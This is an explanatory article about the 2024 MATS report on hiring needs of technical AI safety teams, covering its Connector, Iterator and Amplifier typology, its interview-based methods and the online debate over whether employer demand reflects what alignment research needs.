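# The 2024 MATS report "Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams"

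## What is the report, and how was it made?

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* is a report about hiring in AI safety, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. In May 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues published it for MATS, a mentorship programme for people who want to become AI safety researchers. They interviewed 31 senior people in the field to learn whom existing organisations wanted to hire, and they sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiment and originate research directions, Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and Amplifiers manage, communicate and coordinate. Most organisations wanted Iterators, growing ones wanted Amplifiers, and few wanted more Connectors.

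The authors used "technical AI safety" to mean research on present and future AI systems themselves, as distinct from governance, policy or ethics. They used "needs" to mean openings in the job and funding market at the time. They thought prosaic alignment dominated that market. Prosaic alignment is work on making AI safe that assumes systems will be built with roughly today's methods. They saw few openings for theoretical research that starts from other assumptions.

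MATS, once short for ML (machine learning) Alignment and Theory Scholars, has run since late 2021 and pairs early-career researchers with established ones. In 2024, its central research phase lasted ten weeks. Each participant worked on a project under a mentor, could attend seminars, and had a research manager to help with planning and introductions. The programme has grown a good deal since. According to *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the MATS home page as of September 2026, 631 researchers have taken part and 75% of alumni now work in the field.

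The MATS programme lasts ten weeks, but yams and colleagues say the skills a researcher needs take years to acquire. MATS therefore relied heavily on selection and looked for applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". It needed to know what employers wanted because it could do little to correct the mistake if it admitted the wrong people. yams and colleagues also worried that the field had grown too large for a few well-connected people to judge by intuition.

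The report's second footnote also gives a more specific reason for the project, which was to check the claim, often repeated in the field, that a shortage of research leadership was the main thing holding AI safety back. MATS came to think the claim was partly right. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations whose leaders were overstretched, and even there the ability to manage and cooperate often mattered more than high-level insight. Smaller organisations tended to form around a founder's vision and already had plenty of ideas to work on.

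The report's primary contributors were yams (a forum username) and Carson Jones. Ryan Kidd scoped, managed and edited the project, and McKenna Fitzgerald advised throughout. On 24 May 2024, yams and colleagues posted the report on LessWrong, a discussion site where much AI safety research first appears, under a slightly different title that they later changed. They also posted it on the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement.

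### The interviews

The authors held their 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting between 30 and 120 minutes. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. All spoke on condition of anonymity, and the authors attributed no view to any person or organisation. They published a synthesis, which they described as a "collective, distilled consensus" and thought valuable and responsible to share.

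"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" groups employers by size and kind. Scaling labs are the companies that train the largest AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the report covers their safety teams. It divides independent technical organisations into small ones, with fewer than ten full-time staff, and growing ones, with ten to thirty. Academic labs get a paragraph of discussion but no row in the summary table. Independent researchers have a row, based on evidence from the people who fund them. The authors left out governance organisations because they were not confident they had enough data, but said they were still working on that area.

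### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Connectors, as yams and colleagues define them, are strong conceptual thinkers who link current experimental work to theoretical understanding. Their examples are the well-known alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. Most Connectors can design and run experiments. They use their own theoretical models, rather than hunches or prevailing opinion, to decide which experiments to run and which research agendas (connected programmes of questions and methods) deserve the effort. They take a long time to become useful because they usually have to absorb many conceptual models first.

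Iterators are strong empiricists who run an experiment, read the result, change something and quickly run it again. The central example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic, and others are Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. A newcomer may take up a problem simply because they heard it was useful, and may get many easy results that way. An experienced Iterator makes firm predictions about how an experiment will turn out, acts on the findings without stopping to formalise them, and knows what to run next as soon as computers are available.

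Amplifiers have enough technical ability to be useful researchers, but they do their best work communicating and managing people and projects. They seldom produce the kind of ideas that Connectors and experienced Iterators do. Some build up the field, and others act as second-in-command to someone with stronger research taste, which is judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The authors call Amplifiers' effect multiplicative because it depends on the people they help. They name no individual as an example but say that Amplifiers staff most field-building organisations, including MATS.

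Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot behaves worse when there is no sign that anyone is watching. A Connector might have raised the question because a theory of how training shapes a model's goals predicts this behavior. The Connector would then look for the experiment that best separates this theory from its rivals. An Iterator would try a dozen versions of the test in a week, using each result to choose the next. An Amplifier would notice that two members of the team were duplicating each other's work, fix that, and make sure the people who could use the answer heard about it.

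Iterators overlap with engineers, but the report lists machine learning engineers separately from Iterators among the people small organisations wanted. In a comment on the EA Forum, yams wrote that the job of research engineer suits Iterators well, although its technical requirements differ from those of a research scientist. An engineer can be excellent at building the software that experiments run on without having any view about which experiment should come next. Iterators need such a view, at least in the short run, and according to the report they can develop robust research taste by running repeated experiments and following the wider debate in the field, as Perez arguably has. A preference for Iterators over Connectors is therefore not necessarily a preference for people without ideas.

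"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" treats its researcher types as loose categories. It says that few people fit purely into one type, including the people it names, and it omits many influential researchers whose careers did not obviously fit any. It also says that skills converge with experience, so classifying a senior researcher is often impossible. This caveat is sensible but awkward, because many employers most wanted experienced people. A scaling lab that asks for an experienced Iterator may well want someone whom another observer would call a Connector.

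The report acknowledges several writers who had already divided up the field. Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, borrowed Rohin Shah's distinction between research leads, who choose and direct projects, and research contributors, who carry them out quickly. Wentworth (2022), in *MATS Models*, described three-person teams within MATS made up of a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who draws out the theorist's ideas and writes them up. Shimi (2022), in *Mosaic and Palimpsests*, classified the forms research takes.

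The idea that safety research lacked people who could get experiments working also predated the report. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Andy Jones wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting safety work at Anthropic, where he worked, and that several other organisations had told him they had the same problem. He attributed the shortage to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which let researchers run safety experiments on a real system when previously they could only make predictions. These experiments required custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, he wrote, and few people in AI safety had invested in learning to build it.

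### How much weight the interviews can bear

The report is a set of informed impressions, with very little that would let a reader check them. It gives no list of questions, no count of interviewees by type of organisation and no tallies of answers. It also describes no coding procedure, in which researchers label interview passages according to a fixed scheme so that somebody else can repeat the exercise and compare. On the EA Forum, yams later explained that much of the background had been cut to keep the post short and readable. That is understandable in a forum post, but it leaves "most", "several" and "few" as the only measures of agreement.

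Any one comparison must also rest on few interviews. If the 31 interviewees had been split evenly among scaling labs, small organisations, growing ones, academia and funders, each group would have had about six. The true figures could be lower, because some interviewees were strategists, social scientists or policy experts who may not have been hiring anyone. With so few people, replacing two or three interviewees might reverse an ordering. The report describes the interviewees as key figures in the field but does not otherwise explain how they were chosen.

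The one question available in its original wording is "Could your org benefit from another 'big ideas' guy?" The interviewee replied that the ideas would have to be really good, as many such people did not have very good ones. The answer is revealing, but the question was somewhat leading. The reply might have been more favorable if the interviewer had asked about someone who could tell the team which of its experiments were worth running. Requests for particular types are similarly hard to interpret. In the comments, yams recalled many interviewees asking for something like fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. The published account does not make clear whether the interviewers had already taught them these terms or yams was translating their answers.

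The authors sometimes make the translation explicit. Funders told them that they would rather see proposals within a few established research directions than many speculative new agendas, so the authors inferred that funders would want independent researchers to work like Iterators. The inference is reasonable, and they label it as an inference, but the summary table presents it in the same way as the rankings for organisations that hire people directly.

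Anonymity probably encouraged candour, since few heads of organisations would want to dismiss other people's ideas under their own names, but it also makes the report harder to check. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected in the comments that management was the team's most important opening, and yams replied that promises of anonymity prevented much discussion of any single organisation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether that team was an exception or whether the report had obscured a real disagreement.

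If people who run quite different organisations keep describing the same difficulty in hiring, the difficulty is probably real, and 31 interviews are enough to notice it. Measuring it would require knowing how many posts were vacant, how long they stayed vacant, and how many qualified people applied. The rankings by organisation type seem best read as the authors' judgement about a particular moment, and they warn that interviewees' predictions of future needs did not consistently agree. MATS was more explicit about its second round of interviews, in late 2025, which it described as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", a description that also fits the first round.

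MATS also had a stake in the answers, because it trains researchers and places them with the kinds of employer it interviewed. In 2025 MATS counted more than 200 of its alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations in the field. Hubinger and Nanda, whom the authors present as model researchers, have both mentored for MATS. The authors also gave two examples of the established research directions that funders favoured, and one was the agendas of MATS mentors.

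This interest gives MATS good reason to listen carefully to employers, because a programme that misread them would train people whom nobody hired. But it also gives MATS a reason to prefer Iterators, since ten weeks can do much more for them than for Connectors. The first lesson yams and colleagues drew for MATS was to favour Iterators, partly because they are easier to identify, train and place. Because the finding suits MATS, it deserves a second look. It has some support from Andy Jones, who had described a related shortage from the employer's side three years earlier, although he too was recruiting at the time.

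## Which kinds of researcher did AI safety employers want most?

Every group in the 2024 interviews wanted Iterators most, except growing organisations, which preferred Amplifiers. The table shows each group's preference and the main reason yams and colleagues gave for it.

| Employer | Preference | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at scaling labs | Iterators over Amplifiers | A backlog of experiments, and a high bar for software skill |
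| Small organisations (under 10 staff) | Iterators over machine learning engineers | The founder already has ideas that need testing |
| Growing organisations (10 to 30 staff) | Amplifiers over Iterators | Leaders need help managing people and projects |
| Independent researchers | Iterators over Connectors | Funders prefer proposals within established directions |
| Academic labs | Iterators first, but more interest in Connectors than at scaling labs or small organisations | Academics value links between current systems and older AI concepts |

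The first four rows come from the MATS report's summary table, which compares only two kinds of worker at a time and doesn't show how much more employers wanted one than the other. The difference may sometimes be small. In early 2026, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that larger companies wanted Amplifiers almost as much as Iterators.

Safety teams at scaling labs had more experiments than people to run them, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They asked for experienced Iterators in particular, because someone who can plan and run a whole series of experiments gets through this work much faster. The labs also needed very good programmers, since almost everything they do relies on code written in-house, and many developers would struggle to work in a code base of that size.

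A typical small organisation exists to pursue its founder's ideas, so it has little use for a second Connector, but an Iterator with even modest experience is valuable. Small organisations also seldom look for Amplifiers, because their budgets are limited and the founders can usually do the managing themselves.

This arrangement seems to break down at about twenty staff, when yams and colleagues saw a strong need for Amplifiers appear. Several growing organisations would have liked an Amplifier who also had research vision, but they had noticed that people with vision tended to be worse at compromise. The job required compromise, and the existing leaders could supply the vision, so these organisations looked for people with good soft skills and some familiarity with AI safety. They avoided those whose strong opinions on strategy might make them hard to work with.

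Academics had more use for Connectors because they study a wider range of systems. Scaling labs and most small safety organisations mainly study the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. In academia it is one design among many, and researchers value work that relates it to the older literature on artificial intelligence. The ranking for independent researchers is the least certain because the authors inferred it from funders' preferences.

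### Three kinds of scarcity

The report describes each type as scarce in a different sense. Connectors are rare in the population, and nobody knows how to train them reliably. Iterators are scarce because most employers want more of them now. Amplifiers are scarce because growing organisations need more of them than are coming from other fields or moving into management from technical roles.

yams and colleagues arrive at these judgements by asking how valuable each type is, how easily more could be produced, and how neglected that work is. They ask this about the general labour market and then about AI safety, and the answers differ a good deal. In the general market, Connectors can transform whole industries, but there is no formula for producing or finding them. Universities, laboratories and bootcamps turn out plenty of people resembling Iterators, though not always with the mix of research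 judgement and coding speed that the most demanding safety jobs require. Management skills are common, and business courses and ordinary work experience both develop them.

How easily employers can recruit from outside AI safety also depends on the type of researcher. "Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" describes hiring a ready-made Connector from the general population as nearly impossible, because the best way to learn to reason about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. An Iterator from outside may need six months or more to learn the field. Amplifiers often find work in AI safety with little previous exposure to it.

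Employers sought Connectors least, although they are the hardest type to produce. An experienced Connector can change the direction of the field, but an inexperienced one usually contributes little, so employers wanted evidence before they took the risk. Most would have made an exception for someone with a record of influential ideas. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Kidd explained that such people are already well known and employed, typically leading organisations they founded. Even an eminent Connector might not suit an organisation whose leaders did not share that person's ideas.

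Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. yams and colleagues suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones, who might not be equipped to refine their ideas or lead anyone in the job market of the time. Because beginners take years to become proven Connectors, the field can have too many of the former while still being short of the latter. Training them also requires long conversations with busy experts, and they produce little along the way.

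The report's claims about Amplifiers are harder to reconcile with each other. yams and colleagues say that Amplifiers are in good supply in the general population and might not need special training for AI safety. But they also report a shortage inside the field, and suggest either recruiting more actively from outside or investing in the soft skills of people already committed to AI safety. If employers can readily hire managers who know little about AI safety, it is not obvious why the shortage persists.

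Part of the answer may be that managers in general are available, but many organisations want managers who understand research. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring an Amplifier meant hitting "two bullseyes", management ability and research experience. Kidd thought the nearest equivalent in the technology industry was the technical program manager, who coordinates engineers and knows enough about their work to do so well. MATS's recruitment suggests that research experience is the harder requirement to meet. It had recently hired only 2 to 3% of applicants for its operations jobs, so plenty of people were willing to help run an organisation, but Kidd considered those jobs quite different from an Amplifier's. yams and colleagues add that people familiar with the culture of AI safety may tend to have weaker soft skills, which would make people with both even rarer.

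### Demand by headcount and by value

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, disputed the report's ranking for scaling labs and called management the team's most important opening. The team expected a lack of managers to limit its growth. It had struggled to find one because it wanted someone who knew a research or engineering environment, enjoyed managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda. The commenter also thought the report undervalued research engineers, without whom the team could not have produced *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 paper that identified millions of features, or internal representations of concepts, in one of Anthropic's language models.

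yams replied that the comment was compatible with the report and simply gave a more detailed picture of one team. The team's size supports this reading. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), its members wrote that they numbered 17 that April, having hired ten people in 2023, and that they expected to grow substantially. They were therefore close to the size at which yams and colleagues saw independent organisations begin to need Amplifiers. But this also exposes a weakness in the ranking, because the need for managers seems to depend on the size of a team as well as the kind of organisation it belongs to. A scaling lab with several teams of fifteen or twenty people might have much the same needs as several growing organisations.

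yams also predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements for managers if the shortage became severe, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads. Anthropic was already dividing the work in a similar way. In Anthropic's *Team Manager, Interpretability*, an advertisement from that spring, the company paired each manager with a technical lead who had the main responsibility for research direction. It asked for at least two years of management experience but listed technical experience only as an advantage. The need did not last indefinitely. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a notice online in March 2026, the company wrote that the team had no open posts for research managers but was still hiring engineers and scientists.

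In the reply, yams estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and is responsible for about half of the team's output. That would make a manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. The estimate assumes that the organisation could not have taken on those Iterators without the manager, and that it can find them once the manager arrives.

By comparison, the typical request is for fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors, which is about 81% Iterators, 16% Amplifiers and 2 to 3% Connectors. If each Amplifier manages a team of five Iterators that produces five units of work, and gets credit for half of it, then each Amplifier accounts for 2.5 units and each Iterator for half a unit. Each Amplifier is then worth five times as much as each Iterator, but because the employer wants five times as many Iterators, the two groups account for 25 units each.

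Iterators therefore rank first by headcount, but Amplifiers rank first by value per hire. Headcount is more useful to a training programme deciding how many people of each type to admit, because each vacancy needs a person to fill it. An organisation that can afford only one more salary should consider what that hire would add. If it has good candidates whom nobody has time to supervise, a manager may be the better choice even though most of its vacancies are for Iterators.

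The estimate is only a rule of thumb and does not apply to every additional manager. A second manager for the same five people would add far less than 2.5 employees' worth of work. Many organisations also promote managers from within, which reduces the number they need to recruit. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some people at OpenAI managed ten to twenty others and that one person at Anthropic had 18 direct reports. The field needs fewer Amplifiers than the estimate implies if managers can supervise that many people well, but more if they are badly overstretched.

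yams's calculation leaves out Connectors, but another of yams's comments suggests that they too can be worth much more than their share of vacancies. yams thought that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector working together on interpretability would achieve more than thirty Iterators. Connectors are one in seven of that team, compared with one or two in about sixty of the people employers typically requested. yams also thought that each research agenda could probably absorb more than a hundred Iterators if managers and, to a lesser extent, money were not in short supply. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that an Iterator's value depends heavily on who else is there.

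### How each type develops and is recognised

Iterators have usually already succeeded in another field, often as highly productive engineers in industry or academia. They can start doing useful safety research fairly quickly if they are given a problem and a supportive community. Some develop research taste much faster than others and some never lead a team, but they can contribute throughout.

Connectors take longer to develop. Interviewees repeatedly said that reading and experiments were not enough and that a Connector also needed knowledgeable people to argue with, partly because Connectors are more likely than Iterators to become attached to their early ideas. Some, especially those who reason about AI far more capable than humans, build theories of risk that no experiment can yet test. If they don't also make those theories clear to other researchers, they may be rejected repeatedly,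 which holds back both their work and their development. Kidd told Haimes that when Buck Shlegeris, one of the report's examples of a Connector, was asked how to produce more people like himself, he suggested having them read game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. At MATS, however, Shlegeris typically trains Iterators.

Promising Connectors are also difficult to recognise early. A few interviewees would have relied on measures of general intelligence or on programming tests. The most widely supported method was a series of conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. One interviewee suggested that, to find Connectors, MATS interview everyone who passed an initial screening. Some mentors already interviewed more than a tenth of their applicants.

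Amplifiers develop much as managers do in other fields, by taking on more responsibility as their ability grows. Their backgrounds vary so much that yams and colleagues found it hard to say what to look for, though they considered management experience a strong sign. Good Amplifiers also anticipate what an organisation will need and do whatever is most useful, regardless of its status. Kidd told Haimes that many were former researchers who had burned out or preferred working with people. Kidd thought technical knowledge was generally harder to learn on the job than operational skill. The field still had no good training process for Amplifiers.

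The report makes Iterators sound much easier to identify. If two postdoctoral researchers have spent the same time in academia and do equally good work, yams and colleagues would choose the one with more papers or more GitHub commits (saved code changes). Between two people with the same score on CodeSignal, a timed programming test, they would choose the one who finished sooner.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that these measures were weak and easy to game. One good paper may take ten times as much work as another, some worthwhile projects fail without producing a paper, and some researchers are skilled at getting their names on other people's papers. CodeSignal mainly shows whether someone has practised a small set of problems enough to solve them quickly. Senior engineers also need to write code that others can read and maintain, which may mean working more slowly. The commenter thought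 the measures still gave some information when there were too many applicants to assess thoroughly, and MATS agreed that it should not rely on them too heavily.

The objection matters because MATS favoured Iterators partly for being easy to identify. The measures capture productivity and speed better than the judgement that separates an experienced Iterator from a fast programmer. Longer tests may capture that judgement better, but they take more effort. Kidd told Haimes that MATS still used CodeSignal for some mentors, but that Neel Nanda set applicants a research task of about ten hours, in which they came up with original hypotheses.

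### What MATS decided

MATS concluded that it would favour Iterators in its own selection and training, partly because it expected that, with enough experience, they would often do well even in jobs designed for Connectors. That depends on Iterators getting the time and freedom to develop their own research taste.

MATS resolved to avoid decisions that might select strongly against Amplifiers. This was a modest commitment given the shortage it had described, especially as it expected Amplifiers to create jobs for the other types by expanding existing organisations and founding new ones. In early 2026, Kidd told Haimes that relatively few MATS alumni had gone into such roles.

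MATS would still admit Connectors but would treat their time more like a residency than a bootcamp. It would give them regular contact with other researchers, let them direct their own development, and avoid putting too much weight on their short-term output.

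## Does what employers want to hire show what alignment research needs?

MATS decided to favour Iterators largely because employers wanted them. Some readers accepted that this demand existed but doubted that it was a good enough reason, since the field might be hiring people to do the wrong research. They raised this with Ryan Kidd in the LessWrong comments, in a discussion that started from a footnote.

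The footnote originally described technical AI safety as research that mainly studies the current technological paradigm. Tsvi, who posts as TsviBT, objected that this left out work that is plainly technical, such as pure mathematics, and work that might matter more, such as careful philosophy. He thought "prosaic" would be a more accurate word for the research described. He also wanted newcomers to know that prosaic research suffers from the streetlight effect, named after a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park.

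Kidd agreed about the definitions. He said the interviewers had not excluded advocates of theory, and that MATS had supported several theoretical agendas, including Vanessa Kosoy's on learning theory and John Wentworth's on selection theorems (results about which kinds of agent a selection process tends to produce). He then amended the footnote to cover future paradigms too, and added the warning that theorists would find few openings. Tsvi replied that the footnote now contradicted the title yams and colleagues had given the report, *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, because it described a market for jobs and funding rather than the needs of a whole field.

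Kidd called this a miscommunication, since the authors were describing existing openings, not judging which ones ought to exist. Tsvi, who had taken "talent needs" to mean skills that the world needs, accepted this. Another commenter called the title actively misleading because many readers would not expect the authors' definition. MATS first pointed out that the opening sentence mentioned the needs of safety teams, then changed the title to *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*.

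The new title is accurate, but the question remains because MATS also used the interviews to decide whom to admit. That assumes the jobs on offer are roughly the ones worth filling. In a reply on the EA Forum, yams made this assumption explicit, writing that job openings and grantmakers' preferences were "a decent proxy for the gaps" between the field's present mix of people and its ideal one. The critics disputed this. A side thread about OpenAI shows why a job opening may not reflect a need in alignment research. One commenter put the chance at about 40% that they would later think alignment researchers should have stopped working there completely, while another thought that the fewer safety-minded people wanted to work there, the stronger the case for each one who did.

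### The streetlight objection

Tsvi argued that the main way anyone could directly help align AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would be to come up with new ideas that the field would consider off-paradigm, so able newcomers should be strongly encouraged to look for them. But the way the field distributes money, attention and collaborators, Tsvi added, strongly discourages newcomers from trying.

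Most of the argument depends on the first claim, which Tsvi and several commenters debated using the example of interpretability. One commenter partly agreed with Tsvi, saying that interpretability researchers could choose questions closer to the hard part of alignment, but that many people now entered the field without understanding the problem well enough to see what they were missing. Tsvi was more pessimistic, arguing that interpretability researchers mostly looked for things people already understood, inside language models that Tsvi did not consider minds, and left the harder questions for later. Tsvi granted that easier work might build useful skills and tools, but wanted people to distinguish research that addresses the hard parts now from research that might do so one day.

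Another commenter guessed that only 100 to 1,000 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, so a question might be neglected because nobody had reached it yet. The commenter added that someone has to develop a way to study a problem before others can work on it, and expected the most useful research to start with a simple experiment and a surprising result. Tsvi answered that there might be no convenient, measurable route to the important problems, and that the field seemed unlikely to find one by trying more of the same.

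Much of this disagreement is about how closely today's language models resemble the future systems that Tsvi worries about. If the resemblance is close, quick experiments on current models are a good way to learn about the later systems. If it isn't, an Iterator who runs ten times as many experiments mostly learns more about the wrong systems. Interviews about hiring needs can't show which view is right, because employers that study language models have already assumed that the resemblance is close.

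Tsvi also anticipated the reply that people in the field, despite their mistakes, are still at the forefront, so their combined guesses are the best guide newcomers have. Tsvi thought this ignored how much the experts knew about turning effort into progress. Tsvi believed that a couple of years earlier, nearly all of them would have agreed that their own plans for alignment would not work. If so, they have more need of newcomers who will try something else than of assistants. This seems right, but it supports variety in general rather than any particular alternative.

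Tsvi has no particular alternative. In a later post, *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, based on about a decade of trying to solve such problems, Tsvi wrote that the important ones tend to be hard to explain to others and so attract less funding, mentorship and collaboration. In the comments, Tsvi compared solving alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Even most agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, is like mathematicians playing around, which leads to calculus but takes a very long time. Moving people between existing subfields would therefore not satisfy Tsvi, and a funder who agreed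 would still not know which projects to support.

### A field of 10,000 and 10

A commenter who appears to be Joe Collman agreed with Tsvi and explained why employers' demand might be a poor guide. The field's sense of direction can be no better than its limited understanding. Companies have large commercial incentives, and nobody has a clear standard for what counts as progress. Researchers are also drawn to problems that give quick feedback, which is largely why those problems are not neglected. Work that produces visible results attracts money and people, which leads to more visible results, and a training programme that serves current demand strengthens this cycle.

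Collman asked readers to imagine a field with 10,000 researchers in interpretability and 10 in agent foundations. Most of the jobs, money and concrete ideas for further work would be in interpretability, and almost all the researchers would probably call it the most promising direction. Would it follow that MATS should devote itself almost entirely to interpretability?

What employers want to hire does not show what alignment research needs, because the number of vacancies in an area largely reflects how many people already work there. Suppose interpretability had 10,000 researchers and agent foundations had 10. If every group wanted to grow by a tenth, there would be 1,000 openings in interpretability and one in agent foundations, whichever subject was more valuable. Asking researchers which area matters most doesn't help much either, because people tend to join the area they already believe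 in.

The example doesn't explain why so many more people work on interpretability than on agent foundations. Perhaps 10,000 people chose interpretability because it kept producing good results, in which case its size is some evidence of its value. The example also doesn't show where the next person should go. Ten specialists in agent foundations might be able to supervise only a few newcomers, and Kidd had told Tsvi that this subfield was particularly short of good mentors. Finally, the example is about research topics, whereas the MATS report is about types of researcher. A Connector can work on interpretability, and the Connectors the report names generally link theory to current experiments. Someone who starts from scratch, as Tsvi recommends, may not be a Connector in the report's sense.

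How worrying the cycle is depends on how good the popular research is. In comments on the LessWrong page *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, Collman guessed that most technical AI safety work did more harm than good in expectation. He worried, among other things, that many people might become convinced that a method worked, and that it would then fail catastrophically. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that by the same reasoning most safety work in most other fields would also do more harm than good, which he thought clearly wrong. Someone who agrees with Shah can accept what the example proves and still see little harm in training people for existing jobs.

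A commenter on the EA Forum objected more mildly that returns diminish as more people join the same research direction. If 100 people already work on interpretability, the commenter argued, they have probably found most of the easy results, and further Iterators will add less. The commenter allowed that adding them might still be worthwhile if powerful AI is close and the field needs usable research fast. yams agreed that returns diminish but would have raised the figure of 100 by "a few" orders of magnitude, because the field had such a large backlog of experiments. yams compared AI safety to physics just after relativity, when, in a remark credited to Paul Dirac, second-rate physicists could do first-rate work.

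If "a few" means three, the figure becomes 100,000, and even Collman's 10,000 interpretability researchers would not be too many. But a backlog shows how many experiments people would like to run, and is weak evidence of how valuable the last one on the list would be. yams did not mean the advice to be permanent, and it was closer to asking the field to prioritise Iterators and Amplifiers for at least a few months than to saying that the field needed no more Connectors.

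A commenter named Jamie found the report useful but thought that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need was a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A company that already has one will say none, even if the economy would benefit from another hundred companies. The comparison fits small organisations especially well because most were founded by a Connector. New Connectors may be most valuable at organisations that don't exist yet and so can't be interviewed. The authors replied that they had deliberately said little about the need for founders because it depended on complicated questions about the field's strategy.

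The interviews included funders, who could have expressed a demand for new organisations but preferred work on established agendas. This is some evidence against a large unmet demand for Connectors, but only for readers who trust the funders' judgement, which Tsvi did not.

### What newcomers would need

Kidd's best reply was that newcomers who took Tsvi's advice would find few mentors, jobs or grants, and that Connectors take a long time to become useful even with help. He wrote that one purpose of the report was to show this flaw in the plan, and that people who disliked the situation could found organisations, support mentees, publish concrete agendas or petition funders. Collman thought that MATS was better placed than most to influence funders and should argue for whatever it considered most important, though he recognised that this could put its own funding at risk.

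Kidd also argued that MATS's choice of agendas to support showed that it largely disagreed with Tsvi's first claim. Collman answered that the choice showed only what MATS preferred under its existing incentives and constraints. He asked whether anyone was working full-time to determine which positions the field should have. He thought this would take someone with excellent understanding, wide respect and plenty of time, and he suspected that no such person existed and that the field was just hoping things would work out.

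Tsvi thought openings were lacking because funders rely on people they trust, whose views come from thousands of small interactions about what is important. In this account, paying a bright young person to think for three years without a plan never seems important, so few people ask for the money, and the lack of applicants makes the idea look unnecessary. Tsvi admitted that these assumptions about funders might be false.

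Kidd said this sounded like an exploratory PhD, which can offer three to five years of funding and, with a hands-off supervisor, time to try two or more risky agendas. He has been a regrantor since 2023 at Manifund, a platform where chosen individuals give out donors' money, and he offered to consider applications. The critics doubted that students could ignore the opinions of the supervisors and reviewers on whom their careers depended. One knew of about a dozen professors on a list of willing supervisors and guessed that perhaps one or two of them would gladly support real exploration. Another thought a mathematics department was more promising than a machine learning department.

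Kidd was also unsure that unconditional stipends would help. He wrote that even with far more money to give away, he would hesitate to fund young researchers for one to three years if they lacked mentors, useful feedback, other support and, where necessary, access to the most advanced models. Kidd expects mentors to find the faults in a newcomer's ideas early, whereas Tsvi fears that they pass on the assumptions a newcomer most needs to question.

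Kidd offered to consider funding a revival of Refine, an earlier incubator for new alignment ideas. One commenter liked the plan but thought that conceptual work took about ten times as long to get going as Refine had allowed. Another, who considered Refine more successful than its organiser did, argued that new directions are rare even when a programme does everything right, and that most successes will be variations on existing ideas. A longer programme would need an exceptionally good leader, because it could easily leave talented participants worse off than if they had worked alone. Someone else suggested judging the programme by whether established researchers thought the participants were on their way to promising ideas. That would give quicker feedback, but it would rely on the judgement of established researchers, which Tsvi distrusts.

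The argument resumed after John Wentworth, whose theoretical agenda MATS had supported, published *The Field of AI Alignment*. In the post, which opens with the streetlight joke, Wentworth wrote that he had almost lost hope that the field would settle on shared foundations and then progress much faster. In comments collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd agreed that researchers should keep proposing new solutions, often from theory, but said that new directions frequently emerge from work on old ones. Wentworth also thought that theorists tended to be more capable, because less able researchers chose easier subjects such as evaluations and oversight. Kidd disagreed, and attributed the extra money and interest in those subjects to differences in worldview and to their clearer scope.

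Kidd and his critics therefore agree that well-defined work attracts support more easily, but they disagree about whether this is a fault. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that if good work makes little sense to outsiders for years, funders will find it hard to decide who should get the money and to persuade anyone to provide it, a problem for which the commenter had no solution.

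In a related exchange, Tsvi wrote that MATS would use up a newcomer's energy and push them towards research on whatever is easiest to study, whereas $30,000 a year would let them think for themselves. Kidd still thought mentorship was extremely valuable, but he moved closer to Tsvi's position. He agreed that participants should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and he wanted some of them to have one or two years to explore without depending on six-month grants.

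### How MATS chooses its mentors

The way MATS selects mentors provides some evidence about Collman's cycle. In early 2026, Kidd told Haimes that from the beginning he had tried to understand how the main funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), made decisions, and to build a better version of its process. MATS assembled a committee of the experts whom the funder consulted or would consult, and chose mentors based on their advice. Coefficient Giving liked the system and increased its support.

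Haimes said it would be a red flag, or at least an orange one, if MATS chose mentors entirely according to how it got funding. Kidd replied "not at all". He said MATS had talked more with Coefficient Giving in the early days about which research the funder wanted to support, but had not consulted it on these decisions for at least two and a half years. He added that other funders had been more selective about the research they would pay for.

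Kidd denied that Coefficient Giving dictates the choices, but Collman's argument applies even if no one does. If a funder and a training programme rely on the same experts, both will tend to support the research those experts already value. Outsiders also can't easily check the process, because MATS keeps the advisers anonymous to encourage honest ratings. Kidd compared this to peer review at a journal, whose integrity depends on the editors, and said the editors here are the MATS team and its primary funders. The LessWrong user habryka replied that the published statistics gave too little evidence to audit the chain of trust, and suggested letting advisers choose to be named.

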